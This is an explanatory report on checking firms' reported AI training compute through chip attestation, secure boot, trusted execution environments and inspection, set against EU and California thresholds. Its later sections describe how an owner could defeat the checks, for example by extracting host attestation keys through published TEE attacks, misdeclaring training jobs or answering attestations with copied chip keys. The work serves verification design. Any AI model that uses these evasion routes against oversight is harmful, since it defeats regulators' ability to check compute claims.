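# Using chip attestation and hardware telemetry to check how much AI compute a firm reports

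## What firms report about compute, and which parts hardware could check

Compute is the amount of calculation used for a piece of AI work, usually training a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where adding or multiplying two numbers is one operation. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Governments have begun to use compute as a rough guide to which AI models need oversight, partly because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and partly because developers can calculate it before anybody has tested the model. But AI developers and cloud firms report their own figures for how much compute they used and where, and regulators have few ways to check them. One possible remedy is to collect evidence from the chips that did the work, since some can already sign statements about their identity and record part of their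 activity.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, so developers spread a training run over thousands of chips. They measure usage in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available to a job for one hour, whether or not the chip is busy. Chips are often idle while they wait for data, for results from other chips or for engineers to replace broken parts. These waits keep a job below peak speed, and the average share of peak speed it achieves is its utilisation. Because utilisation varies, two firms that pay for the same number of chip-hours can do quite different amounts of calculation.

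### Who acts on a compute figure today

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these rules, within two weeks and keep records of how it estimated the compute, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 2 August 2026 as the start date for fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks after that date, the AI Office sent model providers its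 first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25.

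The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but states have begun passing their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) covers statutes in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Each developer calculates its own compute total, which determines whether the law applies to it.

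*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all of them rely on figures from the firms. None of the three had set up an independent technical means of checking that a reported total is accurate, or that a firm has disclosed every relevant training run. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a bargain in which firms design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify what the firms claim. For compute, those bodies don't yet have the technical means to make full use of that power. California may go further. The Governor's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), contains a recommendation, not yet law, for compulsory independent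 testing and verification through training, development and deployment.

### Two ways to work out the number

The Commission's guidelines have an annex on how to estimate training compute, and it is the clearest official account of what a reported figure consists of. The European Commission (2025) lets providers choose between two methods. The hardware-based one starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

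Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds that the job used them, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips were of different types, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. One of the Commission's examples is a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

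The architecture-based method ignores the machines and starts from the model. For many language models of the usual design, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. The 6 comes from the way training works. The model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the same parameters to find out how to adjust them, which costs about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula holds only for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, and many large models are not dense.

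The two methods can check each other only if they are independent, and they may not be, because of how firms obtain U. N and L can be counted, and H is on the chip's data sheet, but utilisation has to be measured. Engineers commonly estimate the operations from the model's architecture and divide by what the chips could have done at full speed. A firm that then puts this U into the hardware formula gets its architecture-based estimate back, because the chip figures cancel out. A regulator would see a calculation full of hardware figures, but the result would depend entirely on P and D, which are trade secrets that no outsider has seen. For hardware to check anything, the evidence for U has to come from somewhere other than the model's specification.

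The Commission accepts an estimate if it is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions. A firm could therefore report 0.95 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold, when the true figure was as high as 1.23 × 10^25, and still be within the margin. Errors in N, L and U compound because the terms are multiplied, so overstating each by 10% makes the total 33% too high.

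### An example claim

A developer might report that it trained a model with 10^26 operations, using 50,000 H100 chips at one named site for 67 days at 35% utilisation.

- 67 days × 86,400 seconds = 5,788,800 seconds.
- 50,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second = 4.945 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the peak speed of the whole cluster.
- At full speed for the whole period: 4.945 × 10^19 × 5,788,800 ≈ 2.86 × 10^26 FLOP.
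- At 35% utilisation: 2.86 × 10^26 × 0.35 ≈ 1.002 × 10^26 FLOP.

The firm's claim works out to 80.4 million chip-hours, but the calculation shows only that its reported numbers agree with each other.

Small errors in the firm's figures could decide whether the total crosses the Californian threshold, but not the EU one. The total is ten times the EU threshold, and no plausible mistake would bring it under, since utilisation would have to be about 3.5%, or the firm would have to have had 5,000 chips instead of 50,000. It exceeds the Californian threshold by 0.2%, so at a utilisation of 34.9%, or with a hundred fewer chips, the model would fall outside the law's definition. If a sceptical official replaced the firm's 35% with the 50% from the Commission's examples, the total would be 1.43 × 10^26. No instrument in use or planned is likely to settle a dispute over 0.2%, so chip evidence would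 be most useful against large misstatements, such as a site with twice as many chips as the firm declared or a run that lasted four months instead of two.

### Five questions inside one figure

The claim is really several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Question | What the firm claims | Part of the formula | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips real? | Nvidia H100s | H | Remote attestation: the chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware (its built-in control software), resting on a key from the factory |
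| How many are there? | 50,000 | N | A count of distinct signed identities, compared with sales records and inspection |
| Where are they? | One named site | None | Location verification: trusted "landmark" servers at known places time the chip's replies, or an inspector visits |
| How hard did they work, and for how long? | 35% for 67 days | U and L | Usage counters today; perhaps, later, on-chip meters that the owner cannot alter |
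| For what job? | Training one model | Whether the work counts at all | Signed evidence of which software ran, and training records that a checker can partly re-run |

The chip model matters because H differs so much between models. The Commission's annex puts Nvidia's older A100 at 300 trillion operations a second, less than a third of the H100's speed, so a firm that wanted a lower total could declare its H100s as A100s. A chip's report of its own model is useful here only if the chip has secure boot, a start-up process in which it runs only firmware that its maker has signed. Otherwise the owner could load firmware that reported a false model.

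Checking how many chips a firm has is harder than checking that particular chips are real. If 50,000 chips each sign a fresh statement, a verifier has decent evidence that those chips exist, but no evidence that the firm doesn't have 20,000 more in another building, because chips sign only when asked. A firm facing a threshold gains by reporting too little, and to detect that, a verifier needs an outside estimate of how many chips the firm should have.

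Location is not in the formula, but without it two reports could count the same chips, and an inspector would not know which site to visit. Export controls also depend on location, and the US Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, not how much they compute.

The hardware formula is weakest on the question about effort, and existing chips help with it only partly. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but judges them the weakest basis for a meter meant to work against a dishonest owner, because software can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

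The last question is how much compute went into a particular model, which is what regulators want to know. Even a perfect meter would leave this open, because chips also do other work. The Commission requires a provider to include the compute for generating private synthetic data, even data it discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, all 100 count. The provider may leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data whose results it discarded, and the training of reward models, which score the main model's answers. It may also leave out the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory, even though the same chips do this work in the same run. A developer that recomputed everything would in effect run the prediction step twice, so the chips would perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six in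 the formula. That is a third more, which by itself exceeds the 30% margin.

An honest firm's hardware counter could accurately show a number well above the total the firm must legally report, and both figures would be correct. For example, training a reward model and fine-tuning the main model can look much the same in measurements taken on the chip, yet the Commission counts only one of them. Some of the gap between a hardware count and a reported figure will always come from which jobs the rules count, so a verifier would need to see the firm's records of which job ran when.

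### Careless, cheating and state-backed firms

How strong the proof must be depends on who has to be convinced and which of three kinds of firm is reporting.

A careless firm misreports its compute by accident. It might use a default utilisation figure because nobody logged the real one, or leave out the compute another team used to generate synthetic data. Ordinary records are enough to catch these errors. Cloud companies already collect chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates such records as usable now, though each provider sees only its own customers and none sees privately owned machines. The counters on existing chips are also adequate here, because the firm has no reason to tamper with them.

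A cheating firm knowingly reports a false compute figure. It normally controls the host, the server in which each chip sits, and therefore every log that passes through the host. It can edit utilisation records, leave machines off the list, or split one training run among several clouds so that no single bill looks large. But it doesn't hold the chip maker's signing keys, its employees may talk, and in the EU it risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Checking its report therefore requires evidence that the firm cannot edit, such as signed statements from the chip, the electricity supplier's meter readings and the chip maker's sales ledger.

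A state-backed firm can do all of this and also draw on a government's laboratories and police. It may be able to open chips and extract their keys, pressure a domestic chip maker, or run a whole data centre that is unregistered and closed to inspectors. It seems doubtful that any chip could stay secure indefinitely against such an owner. Ansari, who similarly separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries, argues for a standard of tamper-evidence like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors seal nuclear material so that they can tell later whether anyone has interfered with it. Ansari also judges that the mechanisms a treaty between rival states would need most, including on-chip meters, are the furthest from being ready.

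## Secure boot and remote attestation: how a chip proves what it is and what it runs

A firm that controls the host also controls the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the chip. If the driver reports that the machine contains an H100, a verifier is still relying on the firm's word. Better evidence has to start from something inside the chip that the owner can neither change nor copy, which on Nvidia's recent data-centre chips is a secret key.

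### The factory key and its certificates

Digital signatures use pairs of keys. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key, the Device Identity Key, into each chip's fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that the factory sets permanently.

Nvidia has published little about how the rest of the system works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. They concluded that only one security processor on the chip can read the key. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Nvidia writes that it never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host.

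Anyone can generate a key, so the verifier also needs a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device, to prove that this key belongs to an Nvidia chip. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates on the H100. The lowest is for the key that signs the chip's reports, and the next is for the chip's identity key. The other three, in ascending order, are for the Nvidia authority that provisioned the chip, the chip model, and Nvidia itself. Each key signs the certificate below it, and Nvidia's root key also signs its own certificate.

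Part of this chain comes from the driver, which the owner may have altered, so a careful verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. Otherwise a dishonest owner could supply a completely forged chain, including the root. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain, which Nvidia might do if someone had extracted a chip's key.

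The fused key and the start-up code in the chip's read-only memory form the root of trust. Nobody can change either after the chip leaves the factory. Every later proof depends on them and on Nvidia keeping its signing keys secret, because anyone who stole those keys could issue certificates for chips that don't exist.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A genuine key is not much use if the owner can load firmware that misuses it. Secure boot prevents this by making each piece of firmware check the next one before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the sequence for Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100, and for its successor, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues add detail on the H100:

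1. A small security processor starts from code in read-only memory. On boards that have one, a separate security chip also checks this processor's firmware.
2. The host's driver sends the security processor a first piece of firmware, along with its hashes, public keys and signature. The processor runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.
3. That firmware loads the much larger program that manages the chip, checks it in the same way, and starts it.

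The owner controls the driver that delivers the firmware, but the chip will run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents anyone from changing loaded firmware until the next reset. So an H100 cannot run altered firmware that makes it identify itself as an A100.

Secure boot happens inside the chip, where an outsider can't watch it. It also accepts old firmware that Nvidia signed and later found to be flawed, unless the chip has separate protection against loading earlier versions. A verifier needs to know which firmware loaded.

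As the chip starts up, it calculates and records hashes of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file gives a completely different hash. Engineers call these hashes measurements and the process measured boot. Measured boot only creates evidence for somebody to check later, whereas secure boot blocks unsigned firmware. On the H100, the evidence fills 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

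The chip signs this evidence with a second key pair, the Attestation Key, rather than directly with its factory key. Gu and colleagues describe how the chip derives the Attestation Key from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware, then uses the factory key to sign a certificate for it. Changing that firmware therefore changes the Attestation Key. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the one in the chip's report, a check listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the reference list of everything an attestation result contains.

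### One attestation, step by step

To check one of the 50,000 chips in the example claim, a regulator would request the chip's certificates and measurements using SPDM, an industry protocol for such requests and replies.

1. The regulator generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the firm's server, where the driver passes it to the chip.
2. The chip returns a report containing the nonce, its 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its firmware and driver, all signed with the Attestation Key.
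3. The regulator collects the chip's certificates, checks each signature up to its own copy of Nvidia's root, and asks Nvidia's server whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It checks the signature on the report, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. Using the version numbers, it downloads the matching Reference Integrity Manifests. These are files, signed by Nvidia, that list the correct measurements for each release of the firmware.
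6. It compares the chip's measurements with the listed values, and a single mismatch means that the chip has failed.

The nonce stops the firm from reusing old reports. Without it, the firm could save a good report from a day when it was following the rules and send the same one for years. The regulator generates a new number for each request, so the chip must have signed any report containing that number after the request arrived.

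Few customers do all this by hand. Nvidia runs a cloud service, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares a chip's evidence with the reference values and returns a signed statement of the result. Nvidia's monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, uses this service. A program on each server collects signed evidence from the chips and sends it to the service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence, these checks run daily or whenever the owner asks for one. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use the product.

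A regulator could run the comparison itself. The wiki of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, documents a public interface from which anyone can download Nvidia's reference values. But the regulator would still depend on Nvidia to supply those values and to report whether a certificate has been revoked.

The firmware is also mostly closed-source, so a regulator can confirm that a chip runs the version Nvidia released, but not that this version behaves as Nvidia describes. This seems acceptable for checking an American cloud company, since Nvidia would risk its whole business by issuing false reference values to help one customer hide some compute. A rival government checking compliance with a treaty would have much more reason to object, because it would depend on reference values from an American company.

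### The driver is not in the report

The chip's report does not include a hash of the driver itself, which is easy to miss because some of its measurements are labeled "driver". In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described building and loading a modified Nvidia driver and finding that attestation still passed. The developer had assumed that the "driver" reference values were hashes of the driver.

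A reply explained that they cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. The signed measurements take in that firmware, the start-up firmware stored on the board, and the fuses, and Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". (The kernel is the core of the operating system, where the driver runs.)

The owner can't forge the chip's signature by changing the driver, so the identity check still works. But the chip's attestation gives a verifier no assurance about anything else from the server, such as a usage reading that passes through the driver, so someone has to check the host as well.

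### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected processor mode that prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. TEEs appeared first in host processors. Intel's current version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both create a confidential virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never has.

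Hopper was Nvidia's first family of AI chips to extend confidential computing to the GPU, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). This protected mode works only when the host processor also has a suitable trusted execution environment (TEE). The GPU and host processor then encrypt the traffic between them.

In confidential mode the chip also closes most of its control registers to the host. Software uses these small storage locations to read the chip's state and change its settings. Gu and colleagues simulated an attacker on the host with a program that read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million locations, with confidential mode off and then on. The share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. The researchers could not find out what all of those were for, and asked Nvidia why they stay open.

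For a verifier, the main benefit is that the host processor can attest too. It signs a measurement of the software that the confidential virtual machine loads at launch. That software can include the driver, which closes the gap that the forum thread exposed. The host processor and the AI chip come from different makers and sign their evidence with separate keys. Intel's documentation describes a workflow that covers both, in which Intel's attestation service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the chip.

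Attestation can fail for either the CPU or the GPU while the other passes. In another forum thread, *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a user asked for help with the host processor's attestation, and the log shows the H100 passing its certificate and revocation checks.

Cloud customers hand over secrets only after a joint attestation succeeds. For example, a company might keep its model encrypted and release the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed. A regulator could use the same arrangement to learn which program ran. The reporting firm would give an auditor the complete software image for its training job, and the auditor would read it and calculate its measurement. At launch, the host processor would sign a measurement of the software it loaded, and the auditor would check whether the two matched. This would be much stronger evidence about the job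 than any log the firm keeps.

A chip's measurement can show which job it ran only if the software image is limited to that job. Many training jobs start from a general-purpose image, with an operating system and standard AI software, and fetch their instructions over the network afterwards. Such an image would have the same measurement whether the firm then trained its main model, trained a reward model or answered customers' questions, and the Commission's rules treat these differently. To identify the job, the image would have to refuse any code that arrived later, and probably record which data and model it worked on. The attestation protocol does not prevent this, but the firm would have to build its training software that way.

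Confidential computing also suits this purpose poorly because it protects a customer from the company that operates the machine. When the reporting firm is the customer, as when a developer rents its chips, the protection hides the developer's work from the cloud company, the outside party best placed to notice a false figure. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that full confidential mode turns off the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the protected code is doing. A development mode turns them back on. So for now, a verifier can't get both the strongest evidence of which program loaded and detailed counters from the chip in the mode that Nvidia intends for real work.

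All of this assumes that the protection holds. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also undermines the chip's protection, and researchers have found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP. Nvidia also says that confidential mode is not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious limitation when the firm being checked owns the chip.

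### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode slows communication but barely affects calculation. On Hopper, the main slowdowns come from encrypted transfers between the host and the chip and from an extra delay each time the host gives the chip a piece of work, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Neither has much effect on a job that sends the chip a little data and then calculates for a long time. Hopper avoids a further slowdown by leaving some traffic unprotected. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that when eight Hopper chips work together in protected mode, the traffic between them is unencrypted.

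Blackwell encrypts that traffic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but their method is careful. They ran each job twice on the same server with eight B200 chips and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

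| Job on Blackwell B200 chips | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering users (inference), one chip, tuned software | under 1% |
| Inference on four chips, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight chips, tuned software | about 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable software settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The large slowdown comes from the time the host needs to hand the chip each piece of work, which confidential mode raises from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Software that sends hundreds of small pieces for every word it generates repeats this delay hundreds of times per word. In a test program that sent about 181 pieces per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the whole step into a single piece, confidential mode made it only 1.04 times as long.

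Nvidia measured slightly larger losses for inference in its own test. It ran a large open model on Blackwell Ultra chips at fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous users, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss was nearly 4%, and only two of the fourteen cases lost 2% or less, although Nvidia's article advertises "98% of performance".

Compute thresholds mostly concern training, where the slowdown from encryption is harder to tune away. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, and Blackwell encrypts each exchange. If this cut training speed by 10–13%, a 67-day run would take roughly seven to ten days longer. The model would need the same number of operations, so the firm's chip-hours would rise and its utilisation would fall. Asad and Grunseid measured only one server, however. A run on 50,000 chips also sends data between thousands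 of servers, and they expect that traffic to be harder to protect.

A regulator who only wants to know that the chips are genuine can avoid nearly all of this overhead, because attestation does not always need confidential mode. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide for Fleet Intelligence describes an attestation feature for Blackwell and newer chips in systems that are not in confidential mode. Without confidential mode, the check is a brief exchange of messages, and the training job runs at full speed. But the regulator gets no signed evidence about the host and its software.

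### What a valid result contains

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists each field of an attestation result. Many of them record whether some step of the checking succeeded, such as whether the verifier could download a manifest. These are the ones that bear on a compute report:

| Field | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Nonce match | The chip produced the report in answer to this request |
| Certificate status | Nvidia issued the chip's certificates and has not revoked them |
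| Hardware model | Which model of chip it is |
| Unique identifier | Which individual chip it is |
| Firmware and driver versions | Which releases are in use |
| Measurement result | Whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
| Secure boot | Whether it is on |
| Debug status | Whether debugging access, which could weaken protection, is on |
| Switch connections (optional) | Which links join the chip to the switches between chips in a server |

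No field in the attestation result records how long the chip has worked or how many operations it has performed, so a chip that has never been used will pass as easily as one that has trained models for two years. There is also no field for location, and because the request and reply travel over a network, the chip that answers could be in another building or another country. Nvidia does collect the IP address of requests to its attestation service, but the address identifies only the internet connection, and a firm can route its requests through a connection of its choice. The result also doesn't show what job the chip is running, unless the firm uses a TEE and the host's measurement covers a program that an auditor knows.

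Each result also applies only to the moment when the chip signed it. The hardware prevents firmware from changing between resets, so a report is good evidence about the firmware until the chip next restarts, but the verifier has to ask again to find out whether it has restarted. Daily checks on 50,000 chips for 67 days would produce 3.35 million reports. These would show that the same chips were present and running approved firmware at each check, but not what, if anything, the chips computed between checks.

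### How far this goes with the example claim

Attestation settles one of the five questions about a reported figure, namely whether the chips are real, but only for chips that respond. It also helps with the count, because each identifier is unique and a firm can't present one chip as two. If all 50,000 chips attest as H100s, the verifier can fix H in the hardware formula and a minimum for N, then calculate the most computation those chips could have done in 67 days. But the attestation results would be the same whether the chips had run at 10% of that maximum, the claimed 35%, or 70%. California's threshold falls within that range, so the verifier still couldn't tell whether the state's law applies.

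A verifier can also get attestations only from the chips it can reach, and the firm or its cloud provider decides which of those can provide them. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that many rented chips give an ordinary customer no way to request the maker's attestation. They propose a substitute that needs no special access. A small program times how long each part of the chip takes to reach each region of its memory, and uses the pattern as a fingerprint of that chip and its model. This could help a customer who suspects that a cloud company has supplied a cheaper chip than it charged for. It would be weak evidence for checking a firm's own report, since no secret key protects the timings and a firm that runs the program on its own machine could invent them.

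Attestation also makes it harder, but not impossible, for a firm to pass off H100s as A100s. If the verifier can get signed results from the chips, the hardware model in those results will reveal a false declaration. But a firm that declares A100s can also explain why it has no results to provide. Nvidia's A100 generation had only a proof-of-concept version of the attestation protocol, according to a reply in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. The verifier would then have to rely on sales records or inspect the racks in person.

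## Whether a chip's owner can fake an attestation

The reporting firm owns the machine that produces the attestation, keeps it in its own building and can open it at any time. Intel, AMD and Nvidia built trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect cloud customers, not to stop an owner from cheating. A cloud company that physically attacked the machines its customers use would risk its business for somebody else's data, whereas a firm hiding compute would be working on its own equipment, with months to do it and probably nobody in the building to object.

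Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe a "persistent mismatch between TEE threat models and real-world adversaries". A threat model is the list of attacks that a product's designers try to withstand. They note that Nvidia's list leaves out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from side effects such as a chip's power draw, as well as sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari cites a RAND study that came to much the same view of the H100, finding that the chip's protections make cheating somewhat more expensive but "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

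### What researchers have broken since 2025

The most important result for compute reporting is TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published in October 2025. They extracted secret attestation keys from host processors with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, this took physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000. Intel and AMD say physical attacks are outside their products' threat models, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue a fix.

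Some of the keys came from fully updated machines that the researchers described as "in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A verifier who insisted on the latest security updates would therefore have accepted false statements signed with those keys. The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode, because that mode relies on the protected virtual machine in the host. The researchers could run AI work with no protection and still pass the joint check. But they took their keys from the host processors, not from the fuses of the Nvidia chip.

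Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks earlier. They also needed physical access, but worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD gave the same reply to them.

Physical access isn't always necessary. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when they checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The flaw let an attacker load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. The attack required administrator rights, which a server's owner always has, but no special equipment. AMD released an update. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists the flaw alongside half a dozen other TEE failures since 2023.

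SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a July 2026 finding by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker who diverted the connection could get a client to check a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. One resulting vulnerability received a high severity rating, and an IETF working group is adding formal verification (mathematical checking of a protocol's design) to its standards. A reporting firm runs both the network and the machines, so it could divert a connection more easily than an outsider could. The verifier might then receive a valid attestation from one server and other information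 from a different one.

Chip makers usually patch software flaws, but Intel and AMD have declined to fix the physical ones, so a regulator can't deal with those by requiring firms to install updates.

### What a stolen key is worth

Checking a signature tells a verifier that somebody used the right private key, but not where the key was at the time. The nonce doesn't help, because whoever holds the key can sign a fresh one. If a key leaks, false statements signed with it look valid until the chip maker revokes the key's certificate and the verifier checks for the revocation.

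How much a firm could falsely claim depends on which key it has.

| Stolen key | False claim it allows | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A host processor's attestation key | This server ran the program that the auditor approved | Inspection of what the server is running |
| One AI chip's factory key | This chip is present and running approved firmware | The same identity answering from two places, or inspection of the chip |
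| Nvidia's own signing key | These chips exist, when Nvidia never made them | Comparison with Nvidia's production and sales records |

A firm near a compute threshold wants its total to look smaller, so inventing chips would not help it, but host keys would. With those keys, the firm in the example claim could declare that 20,000 of its chips spent the 67 days answering customers' questions when they were actually training the model. TEE.fail undermined the signed record of which software ran, which is the evidence for such a declaration.

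Forged chip identities matter more for export controls. A buyer who had illegally shipped chips abroad could keep the chips' keys at the declared site and use them to answer attestation requests as if the chips were still there. If a future meter signed its readings with a chip's key, a firm that had stolen the key could forge the readings.

### Revocation, duplicate checks and inspection

Revocation works well once the chip maker knows that a key has been stolen. University researchers publish what they find, but a firm that has extracted keys from its own chips will keep quiet, so the chip maker will have no reason to revoke them. Even after a revocation, the verifier has to decide whether to trust earlier reports. If Nvidia revoked a key on day 60 of the run, the regulator would hold 59 days of reports signed with that key and could not tell the genuine ones from the false ones.

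Revocation is also awkward when a weakness affects every machine of one type, because revoking them all would make honest owners fail the check too. A maker seems unlikely to do this over an attack it considers out of scope.

Verifiers can look for duplicates by keeping a list of every identity that answers, with the time and the site. A copied identity shows up if it answers for two sites at once. This catches a firm that copies a key and leaves the original chip in service, but not one that moves the original somewhere no verifier queries, since only the copy then answers. Ansari describes a registry that would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, and rates it as feasible in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories were making chips of the relevant generations in 2023, so there would be few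 places to start the records. But a registry only lists the chips a firm should have, so someone still has to go and check that they are there.

An inspector who arrives unannounced can run tests that are impossible remotely. For example, the inspector could disconnect a chip and check whether requests for its attestation still return a valid response, which would mean that something other than the chip has its key.

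Inspectors would not need to visit every machine either. The example firm's 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 servers of eight. To conceal a tenth of its calculation by falsifying reports from equally busy servers, the firm would have to falsify at least a tenth of them, or 625. If an inspector picks n servers at random and a share f of them are false, the chance of picking at least one false server is

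1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the servers are misreported, an inspector who checks 29 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1% are misreported, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. A small sample is therefore likely to find large misstatements, which are the ones worth catching.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises a false server on sight, which is difficult. Taking a server apart and putting it back together is normal maintenance, and a firm could extract a key one month and have the machine back in its original condition the next. The inspector would have to catch the firm using the key, for example by finding a server running something other than the program in its latest attestation.

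Tamper-evident seals could help. An inspector would check that a server is sound and seal it, and a broken seal would later show that somebody had opened it. The seal would have to cover the whole server, not only the AI chip, because the TEE.fail attack targeted the host. A site with thousands of servers needs constant repairs, and each repair would require breaking the seal, recording the reason, and having somebody the verifier trusts apply a new one. A large data centre would probably need resident inspectors, or a rule that a repaired server counts as unverified until the next visit.

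Ansari counts physical inspection among the measures that governments could use today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of auditing in the literature Ansari reviews adds short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, but its proponents say it isn't feasible yet.

### Tamper evidence against tamper-proofing

Ansari argues that whether a chip is tamper-proof depends on the adversary, and describes three tiers of adversary. People who write about these mechanisms often treat it as a yes-or-no question.

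Commercial firms that want to avoid reporting or licensing costs would mostly attack the software. They might alter firmware where secure boot is weak, or disguise a training job as something else. Existing protections can in principle handle these attacks. Well-funded non-state groups working from countries with lax enforcement could physically attack chips with commercially available equipment, but only selected chips. States have specialist laboratories that could open a chip and alter its circuits.

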